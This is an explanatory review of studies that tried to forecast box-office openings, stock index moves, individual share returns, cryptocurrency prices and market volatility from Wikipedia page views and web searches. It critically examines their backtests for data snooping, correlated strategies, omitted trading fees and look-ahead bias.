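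In *Demand forecasting with user-generated online information*, Schaer, Kourentzes and Fildes (2019) reviewed research on forecasting sales with searches and social media. Most studies reported that this data improved accuracy, but many had weak benchmarks or no rigorous evaluation. They also ran two case studies, in which exponential smoothing, which averages past sales and gives recent ones more weight, consistently beat models that included the online data. That result applies to products with a sales history, so it doesn't rule out a gain for film openings.

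Wikipedia views can still be useful when better data is unavailable. The Outline's *Netflix viewer numbers revealed by Wikipedia* ranked Netflix's original series of 2016 by the views their Wikipedia articles received on each series' first weekend. The article for *Fuller House* received 755,557. The ranking is a nowcast because it estimates an audience that already exists, and checking it would require the viewing figures it was meant to replace.

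Some newer work uses Wikipedia only to look up facts. *Empirical Evidence on Genre-Time Correlation in Box-Office Success Using Exploratory Data Analysis* (2026) took release dates from it for 200 of the biggest hits and 100 of the biggest flops, but did not use page views or edits.

### Forecasts made before the release

When the Wikipedia study first appeared, MIT Technology Review objected that the team had used historical data "to make 'predictions' about the past". The magazine thought it would be hard to see the work as much more than "a curious correlation" until the team could repeatedly and unambiguously forecast how films would perform before they opened.

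The cross-validation did test the formula on films that had not been used to fit it, but the researchers already knew every film's revenue when they chose the model's inputs and how to score it. The Oxford Internet Institute, where Yasseri worked, confirmed in its announcement that the team had not yet applied the model to unreleased films.

A simple test would give convincing evidence of whether Wikipedia activity improves box-office forecasts. Researchers would fix the formula in advance and publish a forecast for every film on the release schedule 30 days before it opened, using only the theater estimates available that day. Alongside each, they would publish a forecast based on budget, sequel status and Hollywood Stock Exchange prices. One year would cover a few hundred films, including the flops, and a second would show whether the formula's weights were still accurate.

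The nearest recent equivalent uses traffic from AI assistants. Bruce Nash, the founder of The Numbers, has been forecasting openings from the pages that assistants request from the site while answering people's questions. According to EIDR's *Can AI Traffic Predict Box Office Results?* (2026), Nash used ChatGPT's requests alone to forecast $98 million for *The Devil Wears Prada 2*, which took $145 million, and $59 million for *Mortal Kombat II*, which took $41 million. The first forecast was 32% too low and the second 44% too high. Nash sees early signs that such forecasts could work six months ahead, compared with the month that Mestyán and colleagues tested.

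## Stock markets: simulated trading on changes in page views

A share index, unlike a new film, has a price throughout the trading day, and that price already reflects much of what traders know. Page views are useful to traders only if they predict which way the price will move next.

In *Quantifying Wikipedia Usage Patterns Before Stock Market Moves* (2013), Moat, Curme and colleagues looked for such a signal with a backtest, a simulation of how a trading rule would have performed on past prices. Their rule traded the Dow Jones Industrial Average, a stock index of 30 large American companies.

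### The rule

The team worked out how often people viewed an article in each week t, with weeks ending on Sunday, and compared that figure, n(t), with the mean of the previous three weeks:

Δn(t) = n(t) − [n(t−1) + n(t−2) + n(t−3)] / 3

If Δn is above zero, the rule sells the Dow at the close of the first trading day of the next week and buys it back a week later. If Δn is zero or negative, it buys the Dow and sells it a week later. Selling borrowed shares is called short selling, and traders make money from it if the price has dropped by the time they buy the shares back.

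Suppose an article draws 1,000, 1,100 and 1,200 views in three successive weeks and 1,300 in the fourth. The fourth week's views are 200 above the mean of the first three, 1,100, so the rule is to sell the index the following Monday. If the index closes at 10,000 that day and at 9,900 a week later, the gain is ln(10,000) − ln(9,900) ≈ 0.010, or about 1%.

In the fifth week the article draws 1,150 views, more than in either of the first two weeks. The mean of the latest three is now 1,200, so views are below the mean and the rule buys. If the index climbs back to 10,000, the rule gains another 0.010. The trade depends only on the direction of the change in views, not its size.

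Logarithms let the researchers add up weekly gains, and they make a 1% fall worth as much to a seller as the reverse move is to a buyer. They also slightly overstate returns from short selling. If the index drops from 10,000 to 8,000 in a week, someone who sold $10,000 of it short makes $2,000, or 20%, but the formula gives 0.223, which corresponds to 25%. If the index rises to 12,000, the real loss is 20%, but the formula gives about 17%. The team scored its random strategies the same way, so the comparison with them is fair, but profits quoted in percent are somewhat too high.

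The rule's lead time is short. A trader would have had less than a day to collect Sunday's views before Monday's close, and the forecast covers only the following week.

### Page views against 10,000 coin-tossers

The simulation ran from December 10, 2007 to April 30, 2012. For comparison, the team simulated 10,000 strategies that bought or sold at random each week. On average, these returned almost exactly zero. The team scored strategies by the standard deviation of these random returns, so a score of 1 means that a strategy finished one standard deviation above the random average.

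The team ran the rule separately on every article in three groups. The first group was articles on the 30 companies in the Dow, and the second was the 285 articles that Wikipedia's "Outline of economics" lists as general economic concepts, such as macroeconomics, capital and wealth. The third was 233 articles on actors and filmmakers, which should have nothing to do with share prices.

| Articles | Signal | Mean score | Significantly different from random? |
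| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 Dow companies | Views | 0.50 | Yes |
| 30 Dow companies | Edits | −0.09 | No |
| 285 economics topics | Views | 1.10 | Yes |
| 285 economics topics | Edits | 0.12 | No |
| 233 actors and filmmakers | Views | 0.04 | No |

The articles on actors had about four times as many views as the economics articles, so a shortage of data can't explain their score.

Moat and colleagues also reported that the Dow gained 0.27% on average in the week after an economics article's views fell, and lost 0.21% in the week after they rose. Trading on a typical economics article therefore earned about 0.24% a week, or about 0.55 on the logarithmic scale over the whole period, enough to turn $100 into about $173. That gain equals 1.10 standard deviations of the returns from random trading, so one standard deviation is about 0.5. Luck alone could produce a large gain over these four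 years, since someone who traded by coin toss and did one standard deviation better than average would have turned $100 into about $165.

The economics strategies beat the random ones in each full calendar year, with mean scores of 0.89 in 2008, 0.19 in 2009, 0.19 in 2010 and 0.55 in 2011. The Dow swung most in 2008, so a standard deviation represented a larger return that year, and 2008 probably supplied more than half of the total gain. Mean returns were positive for every look-back period from one to ten weeks, not just for three weeks.

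### Why edits gave nothing

Moat and colleagues suggested that there may have been too few edits. The economics articles averaged 1.35 million views each over the period but only 431 edits, fewer than two a week, and 43 of the 285 had no edits at all. Because the rule was to buy when nothing changed, the edit strategy for those 43 articles held the index throughout, and for many of the others it must have done nearly the same.

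The economics result is therefore weak evidence on whether edits carry information about markets. The result for companies is stronger evidence, because articles on firms such as Disney and Bank of America probably attract a steady flow of edits. Strategies based on edits to the company articles still did slightly worse than random trading.

### Why might views rise before prices fall?

Moat and colleagues proposed an explanation from behavioral economics. People are typically loss averse, so losing £5 bothers them more than missing a chance to gain £5. For an investor, the most painful decision would be selling a share for less than they had thought it was worth. If investors do more research before painful decisions, they will read more before selling at falling prices.

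The data can't test this, because page-view counts don't identify the readers. A typical economics article drew about 6,000 views a week, and students may well have accounted for most of them. The theory also doesn't easily explain why company articles gave a weaker signal than economics articles, since an investor wondering whether to sell Bank of America shares would more naturally read about Bank of America than about macroeconomics. Moat defended the idea again in a 2016 review with Olivola and colleagues, *Searching Choices*, but they concluded that experiments were still needed on loss aversion's role in information search.

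A simpler possibility is that share prices fall, the news covers it, and people look up "recession". If prices fall again the next week, as they did repeatedly in the autumn of 2008, the rise in views will have come before a fall, but it would add nothing to what a trader could learn from the previous week's prices. To rule this out, the team would have had to compare its strategies with one that sells after the index has dropped, but it compared them only with strategies that traded at random.

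### The best of many strategies

Moat's university promoted the study with much larger numbers. According to Warwick Business School, trading on views of the company pages would have made profits of up to 141%, and trading on the economics pages up to 297%, while buying and holding the index would have made 3%.

The published profits of up to 297% and 141% are about what the luckiest person in groups of 285 and 30, respectively, would have made by tossing coins. If 285 people each tossed a coin every week for four years to decide whether to buy or sell the Dow, the best result would typically be about 2.9 standard deviations above average, which here means a profit of a little over 300%. The best of 30 would typically be about 2.0 standard deviations above average, a profit of nearly 180%.

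This is a clear case of data snooping. But Moat and colleagues based their statistical tests on all the articles in each group, so picking the best performers can't explain the mean score of 1.10, which needs a different check.

### 285 strategies, one index

The tests treated the 285 economics strategies as independent evidence, although they all traded the same index in the same weeks. If most of the articles gained readers in the week before one of the big falls of October 2008, most of the strategies sold, and that one fall was counted as a couple of hundred successes.

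Views of economics articles probably move together. Students read them in term time and stop at Christmas, and a banking crisis sends people to dozens of them at once. Assuming the weeks matter equally, the returns of two strategies have a correlation of about 0.3 if the strategies agree in 65% of weeks, and about 0.6 if they agree in 80%.

If every pair of N strategies has correlation ρ, chance alone gives the group's mean score a standard deviation of √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N). The table shows how many of these standard deviations each of the two mean scores lies from zero. A mean score needs to be about 2 standard deviations from zero to be significant at the 5% level.

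| Correlation between strategies | Economics (1.10, N = 285) | Companies (0.50, N = 30) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 18.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The economics result looks very strong if the strategies are independent, but it stops being significant once the correlation between them reaches just over 0.3. The company result stops being significant at a correlation of only about 0.03.

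The profits that Warwick Business School reported allow a rough estimate of the correlation between the strategies. If 285 independent strategies had an average score of 1.10, the best should have scored about 4 and made more than 600%. The best actual profit, 297%, corresponds to a score of about 2.8. The scores were therefore much closer together than those of independent strategies would be, which suggests a correlation of around 0.6. With that correlation, chance would produce a group mean at least as far from zero as 1.10 about one time in six. This estimate rests on a single extreme value and could be well off, but the error would have to be large for the original significance level to hold.

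The yearly results are a bit more reassuring, because different years contain different market moves. Even if each year counts as only one coin toss, the chance of four wins in a row by luck is one in 16.

All this also weakens the comparison with actors and filmmakers. Readers look up an actor because of that actor's own films, awards or scandals, so views of the 233 articles probably don't rise and fall together. Their mean score would then be close to zero almost automatically, and it was. A fairer control would be articles unrelated to economics whose views do move together, such as 285 chemistry articles, which also follow the students' calendar. If those had scored near 1 too, the economics result would have meant very little.

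### What the backtest left out

The team tested its rule on the whole period and held out no later years. The rule came from an earlier study by Preis, Moat and Stanley, who had applied it to Google searches for 98 words and found that "debt" did best. According to Zhong and Raghib (2019), in *Revisiting the use of web search data for stock market movements*, a three-week look-back was the best setting in that study. The Google study traded the same index from 2004 to 2011, so although the page views were new evidence, market moves from most of the Wikipedia study's period had already helped to shape the rule.

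The simulation left out trading fees. Moat and colleagues acknowledged that fees would reduce any profit but said that this didn't affect their conclusion about the link between views and the Dow. That is reasonable for a study of behavior, but fees matter to a trader. At 0.02% per trade and up to 104 trades a year, they would have reduced the logarithmic gain over the period by about 0.09, or nearly 0.2 standard deviations. That is a small part of the 1.10 standard deviations but more than a third of the 0.50 for company articles. It is also an upper limit, because a trader who wants the same position for two weeks in a row doesn't need to trade.

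The lists of articles also reflected some mild hindsight. The company list included Bank of America, which joined the Dow in February 2008, after the simulation had begun. A list drawn up late also leaves out firms that the index had dropped, including AIG and General Motors, whose troubles sent many readers to Wikipedia. Using Wikipedia's complete list of economic concepts guarded against hindsight better than picking words by hand, but volunteers could have added concepts to it because the crisis had made them famous.

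The 2008 crash is the hardest of these problems to fix because nobody can rerun those years. A few weeks with very large price moves account for much of a strategy's total return, so a rule that happened to be selling in those weeks looks very successful.

### "Moon Patrol"

Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed (2013), in *Predicting financial markets with Google Trends and not so random keywords*, tested the original Google version of the rule on words that should have no bearing on the market. They collected searches for 200 illnesses, 100 classic cars and 100 old arcade games, all of which they trusted had been known before their data started in 2004. They then applied the rule, with a ten-week look-back, to a fund that follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies.

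They scored each word with a t-statistic:

t = (mean weekly return / standard deviation of weekly returns) × √(number of weeks)

For example, a strategy that earns an average of 0.25% a week, with a standard deviation of 2.5%, has a t-statistic of (0.25 / 2.5) × √400 = 2 after 400 weeks. A worthless signal has a t-statistic above 1.95 or below −1.95 about 5% of the time. If 400 words are tested and none has predictive value, about 20 should pass that threshold by chance.

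| Search term | Type | t-statistic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moon Patrol | Arcade game | 2.7 |
| bone cancer | Illness | 2.4 |
| Shelby GT 500 | Classic car | 2.4 |
| investment | From the Google study's list | 2.0 |
| Nasdaq | From the Google study's list | 2.0 |

"Moon Patrol", the name of a 1980s game, outperformed every word on the finance list. "Debt", the top word in the original study, wasn't among the finance list's top three. In the original study, "debt" had scored 2.3, just ahead of "color", which scored 2.2 but didn't make headlines.

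The game's score also stayed high over a wide range of look-back periods, and was steadier than that of "debt". Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed attribute this to pure chance. The Wikipedia study's positive returns at every look-back from one to ten weeks are therefore weak evidence against luck, since changing the look-back alters only a few trades.

They listed other flaws in the Google study. It had no out-of-sample period and left out trading fees. Its researchers had also chosen some words using *Financial Times* articles published as late as 2011, then used those words to "predict" prices from 2004 onwards.

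Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed didn't test Wikipedia page views, so it is unclear how much of their criticism of the Google study applies to them. They called the Wikipedia study's data a "much more promising source of information", but said they had yet to examine them. They had also criticized the Google study for lacking a control group of irrelevant words. Moat and colleagues did include a control in the Wikipedia study, though the one they used, pages about actors, was easy to pass. The Wikipedia result is also an average over a whole list of pages, whereas the publicity for the Google study focused on its best word.

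Trading strategies based on the finance words in the Google study tended to have positive returns, which Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed thought might be a real but weak signal. Strategies based on Wikipedia's economics articles also tended to have positive returns. But the argument about strategies that move together also applies to search terms.

Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed next tested whether online data predict returns better than past prices do, a question the Wikipedia study had left open. In *Do Google Trend data contain more predictability than price returns?* (2014), they gave three versions of the same machine-learning system different inputs and simulated each one trading the shares in the S&P 100, with fees included.

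| Inputs | Average weekly return |
| --- | --- |
| Past prices | 0.169% |
| Google searches | 0.183% |
| Both | 0.171% |

The differences are well within the range of chance. Searches contained usable information, but a trader could have got about as much from prices alone. When the researchers simplified the inputs to "above or below the recent median", prices did better, though searches came out ahead with another learning method. They suggested trying Wikipedia next, because its counts come more often than Google's weekly figures.

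A proper test of page views would combine these precautions. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026), a machine-learning paper, includes a research task that specifies such a test for the 30 Dow companies. The task requires a model that uses no future data, a gap between the periods used for building and testing it, and an allowance for trading costs. It also requires a placebo test, which shifts the page views by seven days and checks that the signal disappears. The placebo is useful because it preserves the articles' tendency to move together and changes only their timing. Shifting the 285 economics series by many different intervals and recording the group's mean score each time would show directly how unusual 1.10 is.

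### The signal after 2012

Some of the same researchers soon found that the link between searches and prices was fading. To choose search terms automatically rather than by hand, Chester Curme, Tobias Preis, H. Eugene Stanley and Helen Susannah Moat used an algorithm to sort words from Wikipedia into topics. It grouped words that tend to occur in the same articles, such as "business", "management" and "bank". They then tested a weekly trading rule based on Google searches for thousands of those words in the United States from 2004 to 2012, this time with the S&P 500.

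*Google searches hold key to future market crashes*, from Warwick Business School, describes a study that simulated trading on changes in Google searches for topics ranging from food to architecture to cricket. Only business and politics beat random trading, and a rise in searches for either tended to come before a fall in the market. The study used Wikipedia only as a source of text for defining topics, so it provides no new evidence about page views. It does repeat the earlier pattern for financial words, though over many of the same years.

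Curme and his colleagues reported in *Quantifying the semantics of search behavior before stock market moves* (2014) that the predictive value of the terms had "recently diminished". They suggested that automated trading might already be using internet data. If enough traders sell when searches for "debt" rise, the price drops at once, leaving nothing to earn the following week. Interviewed for Dataconomy's *A Team of Researchers Has Found a Way to Predict the Stock* (2014), Moat and Preis said they weren't suggesting that the strategy would "continue to generate profit in the future".

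The timing doesn't fit their explanation especially well, though it is possible. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed found that the original Google word list, averaged over look-backs of up to 100 weeks and after fees, had earned nothing from 2011 onwards, but the Google and Wikipedia studies didn't come out until the spring of 2013. Hedge funds may have found the method earlier and kept it secret. It is at least as likely that the rule worked because of the financial crisis, or by luck during it, and stopped working when the crisis ended.

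Zhong and Raghib tested the trading rule over a longer period, from January 2008 to March 2017, using Google searches for "debt". It returned 95% before fees, compared with 61% for holding the Dow. Nearly all of the gain came between late 2008 and mid-2010, and cumulative returns were flat after 2012. They estimated that random trading would have done better 11.7% of the time, so even "debt", the best word in the original study, didn't give a statistically significant result over the nine years.

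They also tested Heiberger's version, which trades individual shares based on searches for company names. It made money from late 2008 to early 2009 and from mid-2011 to early 2012. The Wikipedia strategies had their two best years in 2008 and 2011, when markets fell suddenly during the banking crisis and then the European debt crisis. Both kinds of strategy seem to have worked best when markets were in trouble.

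These later tests all used searches, so they bear on Wikipedia only indirectly, though the rule is the same and people often reach an article through a search engine. *Wikipedia and Digital Currencies* (2019) backtested a similar rule using page views for 17 cryptocurrencies, with mixed results. Repeating the 2013 study on later years would be easy because the 285 articles, the three-week look-back and the direction of the trades are already fixed, and there are now more than 14 years of later data. If the strategy for a typical economics article had kept earning 0.24% a week, its t-statistic on those later years alone would now be around 2.6.

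Zhong and Raghib's own method is the best reason to think online data might still be useful. Each week it used Google to find the search terms that had followed the Dow most closely over the previous four years, filtered them automatically, and fitted a new formula to those that remained. This adaptive version returned 499% over the nine years, and random trading would have beaten it less than 0.1% of the time. It kept terms more specific than "debt", such as "Wells Fargo Bank", and replaced them when they stopped working.

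Fees wouldn't erase an average gain of 0.41% a week. The service that supplied the search terms provided data only up to March 2017, so the original method can't be checked on later years. Wikipedia's public page-view files would allow a similar procedure, with millions of English articles to choose from. Page views for many of those articles would follow the Dow closely for four years by coincidence, so the procedure would need a very good way to filter them out.

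## Stocks and cryptocurrencies: whether page views add to market data

The index study compared page views with coin tosses, while later studies of single shares and cryptocurrencies compared them with market data that traders already have.

Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed's comparison of Google searches with past prices is a good yardstick for these studies. They used searches for company names and tickers (the short codes that identify shares, such as AAPL for Apple), repeatedly refitted their system on earlier data only, and included a cost of 0.02% per trade. They didn't assume that more searches mean a falling price. A surge can come from new customers, worried shareholders or neither, and they noted that it is easy to find two assets that consistently react in opposite ways.

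Strategies based on searches and on past prices earned nearly the same return. A rank test of the difference gave a p-value of 0.72, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 72% of the time.

### Picking individual shares

The closest equivalent study of page views is *Wikipedia and Stock Return* (Wei and Wang, 2016). For 2,756 companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange and NASDAQ from 2011 to 2014, Wei and Wang tried to forecast each day whether the share price would rise by at least 1% the next day, fall by at least 1%, or do neither.

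Wei and Wang used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, in this case 500. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, and each learns from a different random part of the data. They rebuilt the forest every day from the previous 40 days of data. One forest used only market data, such as the last five daily returns, the share price and the company's book value. The other also used the article's views on each of the last five days and the daily changes in views. The simulation then held equal amounts of every share in each forecast group for one day.

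| Shares held | Average daily return |
| --- | --- |
| All 2,756 | 0.061% |
| Forecast to rise, from market data | 0.215% |
| Forecast to rise, from market data and page views | 0.228% |
| Forecast to fall, from market data | −0.031% |
| Forecast to fall, from market data and page views | −0.031% |

Page views raised the return on the shares picked to rise by 0.013 percentage points a day, or about 3.3 points a year. Shares picked to rise using market data alone beat the average share by 0.154 points a day, nearly twelve times the gain from adding page views. Page views did not improve the results for the shares picked to fall.

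The gain is of borderline significance, with a p-value of 0.017 in a t-test but 0.064 in a rank test. The rank test gives less weight to extreme days, so a few unusual days may account for much of the gain. But more than 1,100 of the companies had no Wikipedia article even at the end of 2014, and fewer than 4% drew 1,000 or more views a day. A test on only the companies with widely read articles might show a larger gain.

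Wei and Wang don't mention trading costs. If the simulation replaces all its shares every day, it sells and buys once for each dollar invested. At the 0.02% per trade that Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed charged, that costs 0.04% a day and leaves 0.188% of the 0.228%. But Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed were trading the S&P 100, whose very large companies have shares that are cheap to trade. Most of the 2,756 companies are much smaller, and a buyer always pays slightly more than a seller receives at the same moment. If that gap is two cents on a $10 share, each trade costs about half the gap, or 0.1%. Trading then costs 0.2% a day and leaves 0.028%, less than half of what an investor would have earned by holding every share.

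Both portfolios incur these costs, which would cancel the gain from page views only if adding page views led to enough extra switching between shares. At 0.1% a trade, replacing an extra 6.5% of the portfolio each day would be enough.

A more serious problem is that the simulation used page views that no trader could have counted in time. To earn tomorrow's return, a trader has to buy at today's closing price, at 4 p.m. in New York. Wikipedia's day ends at midnight Coordinated Universal Time, which is 7 or 8 p.m. in New York, and the total comes out later still, but the simulation used that day's full total. Many companies publish their results just after the market closes, and some of the people who see the news look up the company that evening. The share price then jumps at the next opening. The forest's data included those evening page views, which could easily account for its advantage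 of 0.013 points.

Wei and Wang also found that both rises and falls in an article's views increased the forecast chance that the share would go up. This makes sense if page views indicate how much the price is about to move, rather than in which direction. If a share's daily returns average zero and have a standard deviation of 1%, it has about a 16% chance of rising by at least 1% in a day. With a standard deviation of 3%, the chance is about 37%, even though the share is no more likely to rise than to fall. A large drop in views usually comes just after a spike, when the price is probably still unsettled.

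### Falling and rising markets

Cergol and Omladic (2015), in *What can Wikipedia and Google tell us about stock prices*, asked whether the meaning of page views depends on the state of the market. Their statistical model assumes the market switches between two hidden states, a bear market with low returns and large swings, and a bull market with high returns and small swings. It estimated each day's state using only index returns up to that day. The model was slow to detect the start of the 2009 recovery, when returns were high but swings were still large.

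Their data run from January 2008 to May 2013. For each company, they divided the day's views by the article's average over the previous 56 days, to measure unusual interest rather than fame. They did the same with Google searches for the company's name and for its ticker. Then, for each day, they tested whether companies with more unusual interest later earned higher returns, and averaged the daily results.

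The table shows how much more a share returned over the next three trading days, in percent, for each standard deviation of extra interest. The adjusted figures allow for known influences on returns: the overall market, company size, price relative to book value, and performance over the past year.

| Measure of interest | Bear market | Bear market, adjusted | Bull market | Bull market, adjusted |
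| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia views | 0.044 | 0.034 | −0.022 | −0.015 |
| Google searches for ticker | 0.125 | 0.001 | 0.040 | 0.005 |
| Google searches for name | 0.089 | −0.018 | −0.030 | −0.028 |

All four Wikipedia figures are significant at the 5% level. When bear and bull markets are pooled, the two effects largely offset each other, and the relation between page views and later returns isn't significant. Cergol and Omladic suggest that investors who notice a company become too pessimistic in a bear market and too optimistic in a bull market, and that the price then corrects.

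Adjusting for the four standard influences on returns removed almost all of the effect of ticker searches, which had looked like the better signal, but page views kept most of theirs. This is the best evidence in any of these studies that Wikipedia contains information that market data don't. The effect of page views is still tiny, and the regressions rarely accounted for more than 1% of the variation in returns.

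The choice of companies could have produced part of the pattern. The sample consists of firms that were in the S&P 500 on June 7, 2013, and had traded throughout the period. Suppose two banks both attract many readers in one week of 2008, then one collapses and the other's shares recover. Only the second can be in the sample, so heavy readership in a bear market appears to come before a recovery. Lehman Brothers, for example, is missing because it went bankrupt in September 2008. This bias would matter much less in the bull market, when few large companies failed, so it doesn't explain the negative relation there.

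Cergol and Omladic also simulated trading on the pattern. In a bear market, they bought the tenth of shares with the most unusual readership and sold short the tenth with the least. In a bull market, they did the reverse. Unlike Wei and Wang, they waited a day for the page-view totals to come out.

| Days between trades | Annual return, both markets | Bear market trades only | Bull market trades only |
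| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8.19% | 5.28% | 2.76% |
| 2 | 6.91% | 5.50% | 1.33% |
| 3 | 5.94% | 6.10% | −0.15% |
| 5 | 2.91% | 2.30% | 0.59% |
| 7 | 0.52% | −0.55% | 1.08% |

They compared these returns with 1,000 strategies that picked shares at random and lost 0.25% a year on average. Their t-test gives the daily version a t-value of about 65, but that value depends on how precisely they knew the random strategies' average. By that test, even the seven-day version, which returned 0.52% a year, is far better than chance. A better test is how often a single random strategy does as well. Their t-values imply that the random strategies had a standard deviation of about 4.1 percentage points a year, so the daily version was about 2.0 standard deviations above average and the five-day version about 0.8. Their chart of portfolio values is more favorable, showing the daily version more than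 three standard deviations ahead for most of the period.

Two standard deviations would be just about significant for a rule chosen in advance, but Cergol and Omladic took the direction of the trades from the same years of data, so the result is less convincing. Trading costs are also a problem, since 8.19% a year is only about 0.03% a day, and replacing the whole portfolio daily at 0.02% a trade would cost at least 0.04%. They found higher returns, up to 17% a year, among the more volatile half of the shares, where small investors probably have more influence, but volatile shares are often more expensive to trade.

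A version that only bought shares returned 20.36% a year, against 4.36% for the S&P 500. This comparison favors the strategy because the index included the companies that collapsed, which the strategy could never buy. Holding every share in the sample in equal amounts would have been a fairer benchmark.

### Cryptocurrencies

Cryptocurrencies are digital currencies that no government issues, and Bitcoin is the oldest and best known. They generally have no profits that investors could use to value them, so public interest could matter more to their prices than to share prices.

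ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and Baronchelli tested a daily version of the index rule in *Wikipedia and Digital Currencies*. The rule compared each day's views with the previous day's and held each position for one day. They used views rather than edits because the articles were edited only once every ten days on average, too rarely for a market that can change completely in a week.

The researchers also compared the rule with a version based on price, which sold after a rise and bought after a fall. Average returns, with margins of error, were 0.62 ± 0.42 for the page-view rule, 0.16 ± 0.36 for the price rule and −0.15 ± 0.13 for random trading. The page-view rule did clearly better than random trading, but its range overlaps with that of the price rule, and the researchers reported a significance test only against random trading. The page-view rule's results also varied widely between currencies,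 from a gain of roughly 300% on Ethereum Classic to losses on Ethereum and Ripple.

The page-view rule outperformed the price rule in most periods that ended before January 2018, when the cryptocurrency market began a collapse that wiped out over $400 billion. The rule failed after the collapse began. This fits poorly with the theory behind the rule, proposed by Moat and colleagues, that people do more research before selling at a loss. If they do, the rule should work best during a crash, as it roughly did for the stock index.

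The reported profits are also too high, because the study added up logarithms of daily price changes, which overstates returns from short selling. The error was modest for a stock index but is large for currencies that can move 20% in a day. If a currency rises 25% one day and falls 20% the next, returning to its starting price, the formula records no gain or loss for someone who was short on both days. But a trader who starts with $100 and stakes everything each day loses $25, then gains 20% on the remaining $75 and ends with $90. All three strategies have this problem, so their ranking may stand. The researchers also left out fees, which they warned could cut profits significantly.

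Several researchers have studied whether interest in Bitcoin comes before changes in its price or follows them. Ladislav Kristoufek reported in 2013 that interest, measured with Google searches and Wikipedia data, could account for at least part of Bitcoin's booms and crashes. In his 2015 paper *What Are the Main Drivers of the Bitcoin Price?*, he used a method that shows, for each date, how closely two series move together over short and long cycles and which one moves first. Google and Wikipedia data gave very similar results. Until the middle of 2012, the price moved first. Between January and April 2013, interest moved first, over cycles of about 30 to 100 days. Over the longest cycles, neither clearly moved first from the start of 2013.

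A feedback loop would produce this pattern. A higher price gets Bitcoin into the news, more people read about it, some of them buy, and the price goes up again. David Garcia and colleagues described such cycles in *The digital traces of bubbles* (2014), whose data included 6.3 million views of the Bitcoin article up to October 2013. To profit from a loop, a trader has to know which part comes next, and Kristoufek's results suggest that the order changes.

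Later studies of Google searches reached similar conclusions. Aslanidis, Bariviera and López (2021), in *The link between Bitcoin and Google Trends attention*, found that searches and Bitcoin's returns affected each other for up to six days, and that volatility (the size of price swings) appeared to give more information about later searches than searches gave about later volatility. The working paper *Bitcoin and web search query dynamics* concluded that searches didn't help predict Bitcoin's price in dollars, even though the two move together in the long run.

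*Social media and bitcoin metrics*, which covers January 2017 to December 2018, has the clearest numbers. Daily changes in searches had a correlation of −0.04 with daily changes in price, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.54 with the volume of Bitcoin transactions on the same day. People tended to search more on days with more transactions, whether the price was rising or falling.

### Why the size of a price move is easier to forecast than its direction

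Suppose a central bank is due to announce its interest rate next Wednesday. Traders can be fairly confident that share prices will swing more than usual that day, but not which way. If they were confident of a rise, they would buy now, and the price would rise now instead of on Wednesday. Nothing similar removes a forecast of a large swing, because a trader can't profit from it simply by buying or selling the share. (Options, which are contracts on a future price, do allow traders to bet on volatility.)

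Large moves also come in clusters, because news about a crisis or a takeover arrives in pieces and traders spend days disagreeing about what it means. A forecaster can therefore learn a lot about tomorrow's volatility from that of the past few days. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed came to the same conclusion about search data, which studies had found relatively good at forecasting trading volume and volatility but much weaker at forecasting returns.

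To measure a day's volatility, researchers add up the squares of its short-term returns, often the returns over every five minutes. If a share moves by +1%, −1% and +0.5% during the day, the squares are 1, 1 and 0.25, which add up to 2.25. A share that moves by −1%, +1% and −0.5% has the same volatility, although it ends the day down 0.5% and the first share ends it up 0.5%.

Halousková and Lyócsa (2025), in *Forecasting U.S. equity market volatility with attention and sentiment to the economy*, studied 404 companies in the S&P 500 from March 2010 to February 2021. Their basic benchmark was a standard formula that uses only past volatility:

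tomorrow's volatility = b₀ + b₁ × today's + b₂ × the past week's average + b₃ × the past month's average

All the volatilities are logarithms. The correlation between one day's volatility and the next day's averaged 0.72, and it was still 0.38 a month later. The formula alone has an R² of 0.57 on the data used to fit it, compared with under 0.01 for most of Cergol and Omladic's regressions on returns, so Wikipedia data has less room to improve predictions of volatility than of returns.

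They then added public interest in the stock market, as measured by Google searches, Wikipedia page views, Twitter posts and newspaper articles. This raised R² from 0.571 to 0.578 on the data used to fit the formula. The gain disappeared when the formula forecast each day from earlier data only, over about five years from February 2016. The version with all four measures was less accurate than the benchmark for 65% of the companies, and its squared error was about 6% larger on average.

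A more elaborate method that also used interest in ten economic topics, such as inflation and unemployment, worked better. It built a separate small model for every possible pair of extra variables, and each day it averaged the forecasts of the models that had done best recently. This method beat the benchmark for 91% of the companies, reducing squared error by 8% on average. A version that measured the tone of tweets and articles instead of their number reduced it by about 13%. Wikipedia page views have no equivalent of tone, since they don't show whether readers are pleased or worried.

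The improvement came from the most turbulent tenth of days, when squared error was nearly 10% lower than the benchmark's. On the other days it was about 2% higher. Data on interest in the market therefore seem to help mostly on turbulent days, and a forecaster would have to guess in advance when those will be.

### Wikipedia beside Google, Twitter and the news

Halousková and Lyócsa's study is the most direct comparison of the four sources. The first two columns of figures come from the simpler formula, fitted to the whole period. The last column comes from the more elaborate method and shows how often each source's measure of interest in the stock market appeared in the best recent models.

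| Source | Effect of 1% more interest on next day's volatility | Companies for which the effect was significant | Share of best models that used it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google searches | +0.190% | 98% | 13.1% |
| Twitter posts | +0.128% | 96% | 10.5% |
| Newspaper articles | +0.239% | 68% | 3.6% |
| Wikipedia views | +0.011% | 10% | 3.4% |

A useless variable would be significant for about 5% of companies by chance, so Wikipedia's 10% is not much better. Its share of the best models is no more impressive, since each model had two extra variables chosen from between 50 and 65 candidates, and a variable picked at random would appear in 3% to 4% of them. Halousková and Lyócsa didn't rerun the method without Wikipedia, which would have shown its exact contribution to accuracy, but these figures suggest that contribution was close to zero.

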